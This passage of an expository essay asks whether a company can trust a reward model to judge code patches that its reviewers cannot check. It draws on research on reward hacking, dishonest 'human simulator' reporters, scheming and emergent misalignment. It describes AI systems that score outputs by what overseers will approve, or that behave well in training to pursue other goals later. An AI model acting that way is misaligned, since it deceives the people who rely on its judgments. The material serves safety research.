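The bound is the sum of these terms. The source error comes from the audit. The company can estimate the divergence without labels, roughly by training a classifier to tell date-function comparisons from memory comparisons. The more often the classifier succeeds, the larger the divergence.

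λ is harder to estimate because it includes the best joint rule's error on the memory patches, and nobody can count those errors without knowing which patch is better. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that moves to a new user. A single rule probably works for both the old users and the new one, since people mostly agree about spam, and the new user can label a few messages to check. If the company asked its reviewers to label the memory patches, it would be estimating λ against the reviewers' verdicts. The approval rule would have almost no error against those verdicts, so the bound would guarantee agreement with the reviewers but provide no information about leaks.

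The divergence also weakens the bound. Suppose training could produce either the intended rule or the approval rule, which never disagree on checkable comparisons but disagree on 20% of the uncheckable ones. Then d/2 is at least 20 percentage points, and the bound cannot fall below 22%. A large network can probably also represent two rules that agree on every date function and disagree on every memory patch. In that case d/2 is 100%, and the bound is useless to the company. The company could reduce the divergence by considering a narrower class of rules, but perhaps no rule in that class would handle both kinds of patch well, in which case λ would be large and the company could not detect it.

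### How optimization changes the outputs

All of these calculations treat the outputs as fixed, but a company that uses a reward model to select or train another model changes which outputs the reward model sees. Suppose that one in 1,000 patches from a coding model has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above any good patch. An audit of 1,000 comparisons includes 2,000 patches, about two of which have the flaw, so the flaw adds about two errors. If the company generates 16 patches for each request and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a flawed patch whenever at least one appears, which happens for 1 − 0.999^16 = 1.6% of requests. With 64 patches, it happens for 6.2%.

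Choosing the best of N outputs can make any kind of output at most N times more common. If the company samples 1,000 patches at random and finds none with the flaw, then by the rule of three the flaw occurs in at most 0.3% of patches, and so in at most 4.8% of patches chosen as the best of 16. The test still requires somebody who can recognize the flaw. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, because it repeatedly makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and a rare flaw may eventually become typical. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its starting point, which slows the drift but does not correct the reward model's errors.

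Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. Within each task, the largest models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, averaging 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on chat responses, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

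Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models diverged under optimization. When they used one model to select the best of several responses, models with the same pretraining scored that response lower than the selecting model did, and models with different pretraining scored it much lower. Two reward models with different pretraining gave their top scores to different responses from the same 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and chat. During RLHF on summaries, the reward models' rankings of the language model's outputs increasingly diverged, especially when the penalty for drifting from its starting point was weak.

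These were small models that got about three in ten ordinary test pairs wrong, which left plenty of room for disagreement. The company should expect a reward model with a 2% error rate to diverge less, but still in the same direction, because selecting for high scores also selects for the reward model's mistakes.

### Disagreement between reward models

Comparing reward models can expose errors without any labels. Suppose the company trains a second reward model that does equally well in the audit, and the two pick different patches in 18% of the uncheckable comparisons. One patch in each pair is better, so one model must be wrong whenever they disagree. Their error rates on the uncheckable comparisons therefore add up to at least 18%, and at least one model's rate is 9% or more. That model's overall error rate is at least 1.4% + 0.3 × 9% = 4.1%.

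The same reasoning works with more models. If ten models split seven to three on a comparison, at least three are wrong. The models' average error rate is therefore at least the average share of models in the minority.

This check can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. Two models that disagree on 18% of comparisons could both be wrong on the other 82%. For example, two reward models that follow the approval rule would agree that patch A is better.

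An older experiment illustrates how much such a check can miss. McCoy, Min and Linzen (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their final layer and the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test set, and any two agreed on 93.1% of answers on average. A disagreement rate of 6.9% implies an average error rate of at least 3.5%. The true rate was about 16%, so the check would have accounted for only about a fifth of the errors. All 100 copies gave the wrong answer on the same 526 of 9,815 examples, although McCoy and colleagues note that the dataset's own labels are arguably wrong for some of these.

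The copies differed far more on examples that exposed a shortcut. A model can answer many ordinary examples correctly by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." On examples with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would get 50%. Scores on the standard test did not show which copies relied on the shortcut.

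D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. In each area, arbitrary choices such as the random seed affected how models handled new conditions but not their ordinary test scores.

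Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) report this kind of variation in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the ten gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman. A spread in scores for one answer is weak evidence by itself, because a reward model's picks depend only on the differences between the scores it gives. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to their training objective to remove constant offsets between models before comparing scores.

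Banerjee and colleagues also changed the training objective to penalize a language model more for drifting toward responses on which the ten reward models disagree. With GPT-2, a small language model, 29% of ordinary training runs ended with a lower average score than the starting model, compared with 5% of runs with the changed objective. These scores came from a larger reward model treated as the ground truth, so the result does not count any errors that the larger model shared with the other ten.

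Shared errors also limited the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues built by combining the scores of five reward models. The ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members had different pretraining. But language models trained on the ensembles still learned to exploit mistakes that all the members made. Chat assistants overused formulaic answers, and summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too wordy when rewarded for general quality.

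D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that the training data make almost inevitable. In one case they cite, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a model trained on the photographs relied on the ink. Any model that predicted those labels as well as possible would also have used the marks, so more models trained on those photographs would have shared the defect and agreed with one another.

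The company's reward model could have either kind of problem. If the training labels are perfect, different training runs might learn different rules, and comparing several runs could reveal this. If the labels contain predictable mistakes, every run might learn the approval rule, and all the models would agree on patch A.

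## Weighing the reply that training favors the intended rule

Someone who trains neural networks might reject premise 4, that for all the developers know, training could have produced either rule. Training favors some of the rules that fit its data over others. If it nearly always produces the intended rule, the company has a reason to trust its reward model on memory patches that its reviewers cannot judge, and the indifference assumption in the second theorem of Friedl and colleagues is false.

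Few people doubt that training strongly favors some rules over others. The disagreement is about which rule it favors and whether anyone can find out before relying on the answer.

### The bias as prior odds

In Bayes' rule, inductive bias sets the prior odds. If 80% of training runs would settle on the intended rule when the data allow both rules, the odds are 4 to 1 in its favor. Labels or tests that both rules predict equally well don't change those odds.

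The company's expected error rate therefore depends on a number its audit does not measure. The table weights the two overall error rates calculated earlier. The rate is 2.0% if the reward model does as well on uncheckable comparisons as on checkable ones, as the company would hope under the intended rule, and 7.4% under the approval rule.

| Odds that training produced the intended rule | Expected overall error rate |
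|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 2.1% |
| 4 to 1 | 3.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 6.3% |

All three rows fit the same audit result of 980 correct picks in 1,000.

### Ten wrong labels in a thousand

The odds start to shift toward the approval rule when the labels contain predictable mistakes. Suppose the company trains on 1,000 labeled comparisons, and in ten of them the reviewers chose the worse patch because its description was confident. The approval rule predicts all 1,000 labels, while the intended rule predicts 990.

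Assume 5% label noise, meaning that a label contradicts the rule behind it 5% of the time for no particular reason. Each of the ten wrong labels then has a probability of 0.95 under the approval rule and 0.05 under the intended rule, so it multiplies the odds for the approval rule by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The other 990 labels leave the odds alone. Together the ten give

19^10 ≈ 6.1 × 10^12, or about 6 trillion.

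Someone who started at 4 to 1 for the intended rule should end at about 1.5 trillion to 1 for the approval rule.

A small difference in description length could offset that advantage. Suppose an ideal learner halves the prior probability of a rule for every extra bit needed to describe it. The intended rule would then be as probable as the approval rule if its description were about 43 bits shorter, which is the length of five or six characters of plain text. A description of the reviewers' habits could easily take more than that. But the description has a fixed length, while the number of mistakes grows with the data, so collecting more labels of the same quality makes the problem worse. At the same 1% error rate, 100,000 labels would give the approval rule an advantage of about 4,250 bits.

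Multiplying the ten factors together assumes that, if the intended rule is correct, the wrong labels are independent accidents. If all ten came from one tired reviewer on one afternoon, they are closer to a single accident, and the combined factor could be as low as 19. A person weighing the evidence can allow for this, but the standard training penalty doesn't, because it adds up the penalty for each pair separately. The result also depends on the assumed noise rate. At 20%, each wrong label contributes a factor of 4, and ten independent ones give a factor of about a million.

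The odds also compare only two rules. A network could instead learn a hybrid that follows the intended rule everywhere except on tidy, confidently described patches, where it copies the reviewers' judgments. This hybrid fits all 1,000 labels as well as the approval rule does and would make far fewer mistakes elsewhere. It would still choose patch A, which is short and well commented.

Cleaning the labels changes the result sharply:

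| What the company does with the ten wrong labels | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| Leaves them in | × 6 trillion for the approval rule |
| Discards seven | × 6,859 for the approval rule |
| Discards nine | × 19 for the approval rule |
| Discards all ten | None |
| Has specialists correct all ten | × 6 trillion for the intended rule |

The effect reverses in the last row because a corrected label contradicts what the reviewers would have concluded. Correcting mistakes therefore helps much more than deleting them, but the company has to find them first. Its reviewers would confirm their own errors, and specialists who recheck 100 labels at random would on average find one of the ten mistakes.

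Correction also creates a competing rule, which predicts what the specialists would conclude. Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem with the vault when they considered having a trusted person stage a theft and then label the scene from knowledge of what they did. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get such scenes wrong, but one that checks for every trick a human could think of would get them right and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

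### Which rule is easier to learn

With perfect labels, only the bias of training determines which rule the reward model learns, so the question is which rule training would reach more easily. One argument for the intended rule is that a reward model usually begins as a language model that has already been trained on a great deal of code and discussion of code. If it already represents whether a patch releases memory too early, it can learn the intended rule by connecting that fact to the score. To learn the approval rule, it would also have to predict how a reviewer would judge the patch, which seems like extra work.

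There are two reasons to doubt that training favors the intended rule. First, a language model has also read an enormous amount of human opinion, so it may already have learned what reviewers like. Second, a hurried review is a shallow process, which a network may be able to imitate with little computation. Tracing when each part of a program reads a block of memory probably takes more computation than noticing that a patch is tidy. In Wen and colleagues' study, a rule based on two easy tests predicted reviewers' verdicts better than correctness did.

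Christiano and colleagues proposed several regularizers, which are extra penalties in the training objective on some property of the network itself, such as its complexity. They chose regularizers that should favor the direct translator over the human simulator, then tried to imagine a case in which each would fail.

Penalizing complexity seems to favor the translator, because it only has to locate each human concept in the predictor, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the translator's complexity grows with the predictor's, and the simulator's does not. A predictor might calculate in terms of atoms or physical fields, and translating that into the number of people in a room could take a very complicated function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model of the reviewers takes 1,000 units to describe and translation takes 1 unit for every million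 parameters in the predictor. Translation then takes 100 units for a predictor with 100 million parameters and 10,000 units for one with 10 billion. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is not realistic and could not be scaled up forever. Even so, a bias toward the translator that developers have measured in small models could reverse in larger ones.

Penalizing computation time could favor the translator, because the simulator has to reason through its model of a person to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. This argument fails if the training questions are easy, because simulating a person then takes a fixed, modest amount of time, and reading the answer out of a huge predictor may take longer. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the one about complexity. They leave open whether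 a clever set of hard training questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

Penalizing a reporter for using information the predictor computes late can still favor a dishonest reporter. The penalty is meant to favor honesty because the predictor works out what happens in the vault before it works out what the camera will show. But suppose a careful robber hacks the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the hack succeeds, it is certain that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but still unsettled whether it will disappear. A reporter under pressure to answer early can say "safe" at that point. The same thing could happen with patch A, since a reader can tell that reviewers will like it long before working out what the memory does.

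Smoothness is another candidate, and it could favor either rule. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera faster and faster, until it moves too quickly to appear on video. At that speed the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", while the truth stays the same. One entry for the Alignment Research Center's prize therefore proposed penalizing reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state barely changes. The Center replied that internal states need not change smoothly, since a predictor that stores facts as sentences can reverse a fact by inserting "not". For code, the human simulator may be the smoother rule. Moving one line can make patch A safe, so the correct score should jump, but a hurried reviewer would hardly notice the change.

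Another proposal submitted for the prize resembles what the Center calls a common optimistic view among machine learning researchers. Developers would train honest reporters for small predictors and then make only small adjustments as the predictors grow, in the hope that staying honest always takes a smaller change than becoming dishonest. The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, different way of predicting the world. The reporter needs new machinery to read it, and simulating a person may be the smaller addition. The reporter would then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor stores them.

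These counterexamples describe conceivable failures, and nobody has measured how often they would occur. Christiano put the chance that some strategy works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. A company using today's networks has no calculation showing whether such failures are likely or unlikely.

### Why simplicity does not separate wishes from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved results that count against the hope that the intended rule is the simplest explanation of the reviewers' verdicts. They studied an AI that tries to infer what a person wants by watching them act, when the person sometimes acts against their own interests.

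Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function R gives how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behavior, including every bias and blind spot. Observers see only the resulting policy π, and any pair with p(R) = π fits it perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI already knows the policy completely, so further observation cannot help it choose among these pairs.

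For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behavior. The company's reviewers could fit all of these accounts:

| What the reviewers want | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Patches that work and do not leak data | Sensibly, but tidy descriptions mislead them when time is short |
| Exactly the patches they approve | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit that happens to produce these verdicts |
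| Patches that fail and leak data | By choosing what someone with the opposite wishes would choose |

People would consider the first account the sensible one. The approval rule corresponds to the second, in which reviewers never make mistakes because their verdicts define what they want.

An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. Their argument has three steps:

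1. Any complete account must be enough to reproduce the behavior, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself.
2. The second and third accounts consist of that shortest description plus a few short instructions, so they are among the simplest possible.
3. The sensible account also has to specify where wishes end and mistakes begin, which makes it longer.

The fourth account is about as complex as the sensible one, because the only difference is a reversed sign in the wishes and another in the planner. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what the reviewers want from the exact opposite.

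The result depends on a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the central claims only semi-formally. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, also does not minimize Kolmogorov complexity. So the result does not predict that a reward model will learn the approval rule, but it does show that "training favors the intended rule" does not follow from "training favors simple rules" alone.

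Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs normative assumptions, which are claims about people's wishes or reasoning that nobody can deduce from behavior alone. People make such assumptions constantly. It would help the company to assume that a reviewer's verdict after a week counts for more than the same reviewer's verdict after ten minutes. That assumption is reasonable, but the company has to build it into the training data.

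### The dispute over counting arguments

A related dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training to pursue some other goal later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument for expecting it. According to this argument, many goals would lead a system to scheme and only a few would make it behave well honestly, so training is more likely to produce a schemer.

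In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against this reasoning with a parallel argument about a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has about 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions give wrong answers to the other problems. By this reasoning, the network should memorize its examples and fail at everything else, yet real networks learn to add.

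Training can produce networks that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. Those networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. Belrose and Pope conclude that it is wrong to treat every possible network as equally likely, and they put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

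Critics in the comments replied that a sensible counting argument gives simple rules more weight, and so predicts that networks generalize. Suppose a network's behavior depends on a string of 20 bits. A rule specified by 5 bits leaves 15 free, so 32,768 strings implement it, while only 1,024 strings implement a rule that needs 10 bits. The critics consider counting and simplicity the same argument, and they think most simple goals are still wrong. Belrose and Pope had already objected that "simple" is ambiguous. They argued that if it means having a short description in an efficient language, it is only another word for "likely" and can't be used to work out what is likely.

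*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 post, takes a middle position, treating counting as some evidence but giving it less weight the further the count is from how developers actually train systems. It uses a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand, in which an equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, followed by a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if "random" means choosing two endpoints, 1/2 if it means choosing a point along a radius, and 1/4 if it means choosing the chord's midpoint. The question has no answer unless we know the process that draws the chord.

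In the company's case, the addition example rules out only arbitrary rivals, such as "pick the worse patch on Tuesdays". A network that learns the approval rule has generalized correctly, from the reviewers' labels to the verdicts they would give on new patches. Belrose and Pope argue that training shapes nearly all AI systems to mimic their training data. If so, a reward model trained on reviewers' verdicts might be expected to mimic the reviewers. Belrose and Pope also argue that deep learning would have no economic value unless it generalized as people want. That is true of outputs whose quality customers can see, but it is little evidence about leaks that nobody has noticed.

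A commenter in the same discussion cites a more useful case, in which training favored the unintended rule. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI player to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. So a wrong bias can be easy to correct if someone can supply examples on which the intended and unintended rules disagree. The company's reviewers cannot supply such examples for the memory patches.

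### A strong bias that surprised its discoverers

Emergent misalignment shows how powerful and unexpected these leanings can be. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on examples of insecure code, it also gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". The training data fitted both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, roughly "be harmful", and models often learned something closer to the broad one. Matched control datasets did not have this effect.

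Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training toward a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time. They found no run that fitted the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere, so the bias toward the broader solution seems robust in that setting. They also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree.

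Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that researchers could have predicted the effect from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Their design had four steps:

1. They took 2,000 real user prompts and kept the 822 that a small model could answer harmfully when told to be evil.
2. For each prompt, they measured how far its activations in the original model lay from the average of the fine-tuning prompts.
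3. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, covering 12 combinations of model and dataset.
4. Another language model scored how evil each response was, from 0 to 100.

Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance from that data and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

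The correlation makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues calculated it on averages of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best-performing network layer, though many other layers showed the same pattern. When people scored a sample of 200 responses, their scores correlated with the judge's at only 0.60. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict the alignment scores of single prompts, and explained between 20% and 50% of the variation.

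Superficial features of the data also changed the outcome. Li and colleagues kept the content of their training examples and changed only the format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as a function that returns the same advice. This reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples restored good behavior, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice, so the safe training seemed to have a lasting effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

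These studies concern models that write text, and a reward model only scores it, so the comparison is loose, but they still bear on premise 4. Li and colleagues say that Betley's group discovered the effect by accident, and the methods for predicting it came only after researchers had trained many misaligned models and seen the results. A developer reasoning from first principles in 2024 would probably have expected fine-tuning on insecure code to produce only insecure code. If the influence of fine-tuning fades with distance from the training data, as the distance result suggests, the company's labels on date functions may have little effect on scores for memory patches, and habits left over from pretraining may decide those scores instead.

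### When a bias is good enough to rely on

The company could measure a bias by training many reward models in a setting where the two rules predict different picks and somebody knows the right answer. If it can accept an expected overall error rate of 2.5%, and the error rate is 2.0% under the intended rule and 7.4% under the approval rule, then the chance that training produces the approval rule must be at most about 9%. If 31 independent training runs all produced the intended rule, that would support such a bound with 95% confidence. Twenty such runs would support a bound of only about 14% at the same confidence level.

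The runs need to vary in more than the random seed. Reward models with the same pretraining and labels can make the same mistake, so 31 of them may provide little more evidence than one. The runs should differ in the pretrained model, the format and length of the examples, and the reviewers who wrote the labels. The labels should also contain mistakes at a realistic rate, because a bias that favors the intended rule when labels are perfect may be too weak to do so when ten in every thousand are predictably wrong.

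If researchers correctly predict several times which rule a new kind of reward model will learn, they have evidence that they understand training's bias and have not merely described it. Explaining the results afterward is weaker evidence. The predictions should include cases where they expect the model to learn the approval rule, since a theory that always predicts the intended rule would pass every test in a setting that happens to be easy.

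Christiano and colleagues' argument about complexity implies that training could favor the intended rule in every small network but a different rule in a large one. The company should therefore test reward models of several sizes, including the one it plans to use, and check whether the share that learn the intended rule declines as the models grow. A steady 100% would be reassuring, but a fall from 100% to 92% would be a reason not to extrapolate to larger models, even though 92% would be acceptable by itself.

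## Testing transfer on hard problems whose answers are known

Developers can measure which rule training produces by using hard problems with known answers, as long as they keep those answers out of training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a domain, such as competition mathematics, in which people have reliably settled hard problems as well as easy ones.
2. Split the problems into easy and hard, and hide the answers to the hard ones.
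3. Train the reward model on easy problems only, and use only easy problems to decide when to stop training and which version to keep.
4. Score the reward model on the hard problems, using the hidden answers.
5. Train an otherwise identical reward model with the hard answers, and compare the two.

Step 5 helps explain a failure. Suppose the reward model trained on easy problems gets 70% of the hard ones right. If the model trained with the hard answers gets only 71%, the problems are probably too hard for a network of that size. If it gets 95%, the network could judge them, but training on the easy labels did not bring that ability out.

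The company could call a comparison easy if reviewers settle it in ten minutes and hard if it takes a specialist a week. Suppose it collects 100 hard comparisons, and hurried reviewers would choose the worse patch in 20 of them. A reward model that follows the approval rule would get about 80 right, and one that follows the intended rule might get 98. The difference comes entirely from the 20 comparisons the reviewers would misjudge, so if the company instead filled its hard set with patches that are slow to read but that reviewers still judge correctly, both models would score 98 and the test could not distinguish them.

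### Choosing the hard set, the ceiling and the baseline

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used seven measures of how hard a question is, including school grade, an expert's rating, the number of reasoning steps and how poorly smaller models predicted the answer. The measures correlated only weakly, so a model could transfer well by one measure and badly by another. For a reward model, the relevant measure is how hard an output is for the evaluators to judge. A large network could easily spot a memory leak in a patch that every hurried reviewer misses.

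Transfer from easy problems is measured against a ceiling, which is the score of a model trained with the hard answers. People make more mistakes when they label hard problems, and training on those mistakes can lower the ceiling and make transfer look better than it is. Hase and colleagues simulated this by giving hard training questions twice the label error rate of easy ones. Once the rates reached 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones, training on easy questions gave better results on the hard test than training on hard questions.

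Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR). They replaced human evaluators with a small model, the weak supervisor, which labels the training examples. A larger model, the strong student, learns from those labels. The strong ceiling is a copy of the larger model that learns from the right answers. Then

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

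where each term is a model's accuracy on the same test. If the supervisor gets 60%, the student 68% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 8 / 20 = 0.4. It is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

A high PGR does not imply a low error rate. With the same supervisor and ceiling, a student with a PGR of 0.97 still gets 20.6% of the problems wrong. The company needs the error rate for its calculations, so it should ask for both numbers.

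The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Hase and colleagues compared the student with the same large model before it had received any labels, and called the resulting fraction the supervision gap recovered. If the large model already gets 66% without training, this fraction is (68 − 66) / (80 − 66), or 14%, for the same experiment that gave a PGR of 0.4. The PGR is higher because it counts ability the model had before training as a gain from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues also found in chess that students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model with no further training.

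### Reward models trained on easy mathematics and code

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the company's problem. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. They trained reward models on the easy problems, partly with human labels that mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. Then they used the models to choose among solutions to problems from every level.

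The main method was weighted voting. A language model, the generator, writes many solutions to a problem. Weighted voting adds up the reward model's scores for the solutions that reach each final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. In one level 5 problem, a robot travels 1 kilometer in 2.5 hours, and the task is to find how far it goes in 90 seconds. The most common answer, 36 meters, had 139 votes from solutions that mixed up hours and seconds. The correct answer, 10 meters, had 99. The reward model's scores totaled 11.3 for 36 meters and 23.7 for 10 meters, so weighted voting chose correctly.

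Weighted voting consistently beat a simple majority vote, and its advantage was larger on hard problems than on easy ones. This is evidence of transfer, because the reward model had learned only from problems at levels 1 to 3.

The gains were much smaller when Sun and colleagues used the reward model to train the generator by reinforcement learning. These are the results for a generator with 7 billion parameters:

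| Training of the generator | Accuracy, levels 1–3 | Accuracy, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Easy problems, rewarded for right answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| All problems, rewarded for right answers, with the hard answers supplied | 42.0% | 10.7% |
| All problems, with the easy answers and the reward model's scores | 45.4% | 14.9% |

The overall accuracies imply that the test contained 262 hard problems, so the number the generator solved rose from 32 to 39. The last row is only two problems ahead of training on easy problems without the reward model. Sun and colleagues' headline accuracy of 34.0% comes from a run with different training data and covers all five levels. In that run, accuracy on the hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%.

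The third row is meant to be the ceiling, but it is the lowest result on hard problems. Sun and colleagues chose not to calculate the fraction of the gap recovered because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat models trained on everything, which would make that fraction meaningless.

They also trained reward models on introductory programming problems and used them to pick the best of 16 programs. The table gives the share of problems solved, with a generator and a reward model of 34 billion parameters each:

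| Difficulty | One program, no selection | Reward model's pick from 16 | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 21.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Interview | 3.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Competition | 0.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

The last column shows the best result any reward model could achieve. When at least one of the 16 programs was correct, the reward model chose a correct one on 68% of introductory problems, 58% of interview problems and 38% of competition problems. The competition figure is based on only three successes in eight, and the choice is probably harder on difficult problems because fewer of the 16 programs are correct. Even so, the reward model clearly helped on interview problems, a level it had not trained on.

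Neither task includes an evaluator whose mistakes the reward model could copy. The labels on easy problems were mostly right, so these experiments test what training on good labels produces, whereas the company's labels also contain predictable mistakes.

### How transfer changes with distance and size

Hase and colleagues tested question-answering models rather than reward models, but they measured transfer over wider gaps in difficulty. They trained models on easy questions about school science, college-level science and mathematics, general knowledge and arithmetic, and tested them on hard ones. In the main experiments, which used a model with 70 billion parameters and eight to ten worked examples in the prompt, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the supervision gap. On two of the four datasets, easy and hard examples worked equally well.

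Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples draw out knowledge the model acquired in pretraining, whatever the difficulty of the question. To check whether the examples only taught the format of the task, they tried trivially simple examples in the same format. Accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were, so format was not the whole explanation.

The recovered gap shrank when the examples were much easier than the test. On college science and mathematics questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025) found a sharper limit in small models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by an average of 38 percentage points on familiar types of problem and 19 points on moderately harder versions, but training on levels 1 to 4 barely helped on level 5. These models were solving problems rather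 than scoring solutions, and the coding results of Sun and colleagues suggest that scoring may transfer further. The company should still expect transfer to weaken as the test problems become harder relative to the examples.

Model size mattered less in the experiments of Hase and colleagues, where the recovered gap on college questions was close to 100% at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. This is evidence against the worry that a bias toward the intended rule reverses as networks grow, at least over a tenfold range of sizes and for questions whose answers people know. Burns and colleagues tested a far wider range and found that the effect of size depended on the task.

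### Supervisors that make mistakes

Burns and colleagues used a supervisor that could make mistakes on any problem. They used models related to GPT-4 whose training computation differed by a factor of up to 10 million. For each task, they trained a weak supervisor on the right answers for half the data, had it label the other half, and trained a strong student on those labels.

They tried 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the human comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models. In nearly every setting the student beat its supervisor, but by very different amounts:

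| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Best improvement reported |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest supervisor and the largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Better results from training models of intermediate size in sequence |
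| Reward modeling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4, with help from the right answers |

The improvement on language datasets came from adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later tried several modifications to this kind of training, and only the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently.

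Results were weakest on reward modeling, one of the three tasks. With the invented accuracies from the earlier example, recovering a tenth of the gap would lift a student from 60% to 62%, though the same network could reach 80%. Burns and colleagues raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without using the human preferences. Stopping training at the best moment brought the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but they found that moment by checking against the right answers, which a developer would not have.

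The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 60% of pairs and its student agrees with it on 75%, then the student must repeat the supervisor's mistake on at least 15% of all pairs. Burns and colleagues found this pattern on all three tasks, with agreement often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's errors more closely. With unlimited data, ordinary training would produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of 0.

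Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging if more capable networks learn the truth more easily than their supervisor's errors, but less so if the errors of small networks are simply hard for large networks to reproduce.

### Automated research on the same problem

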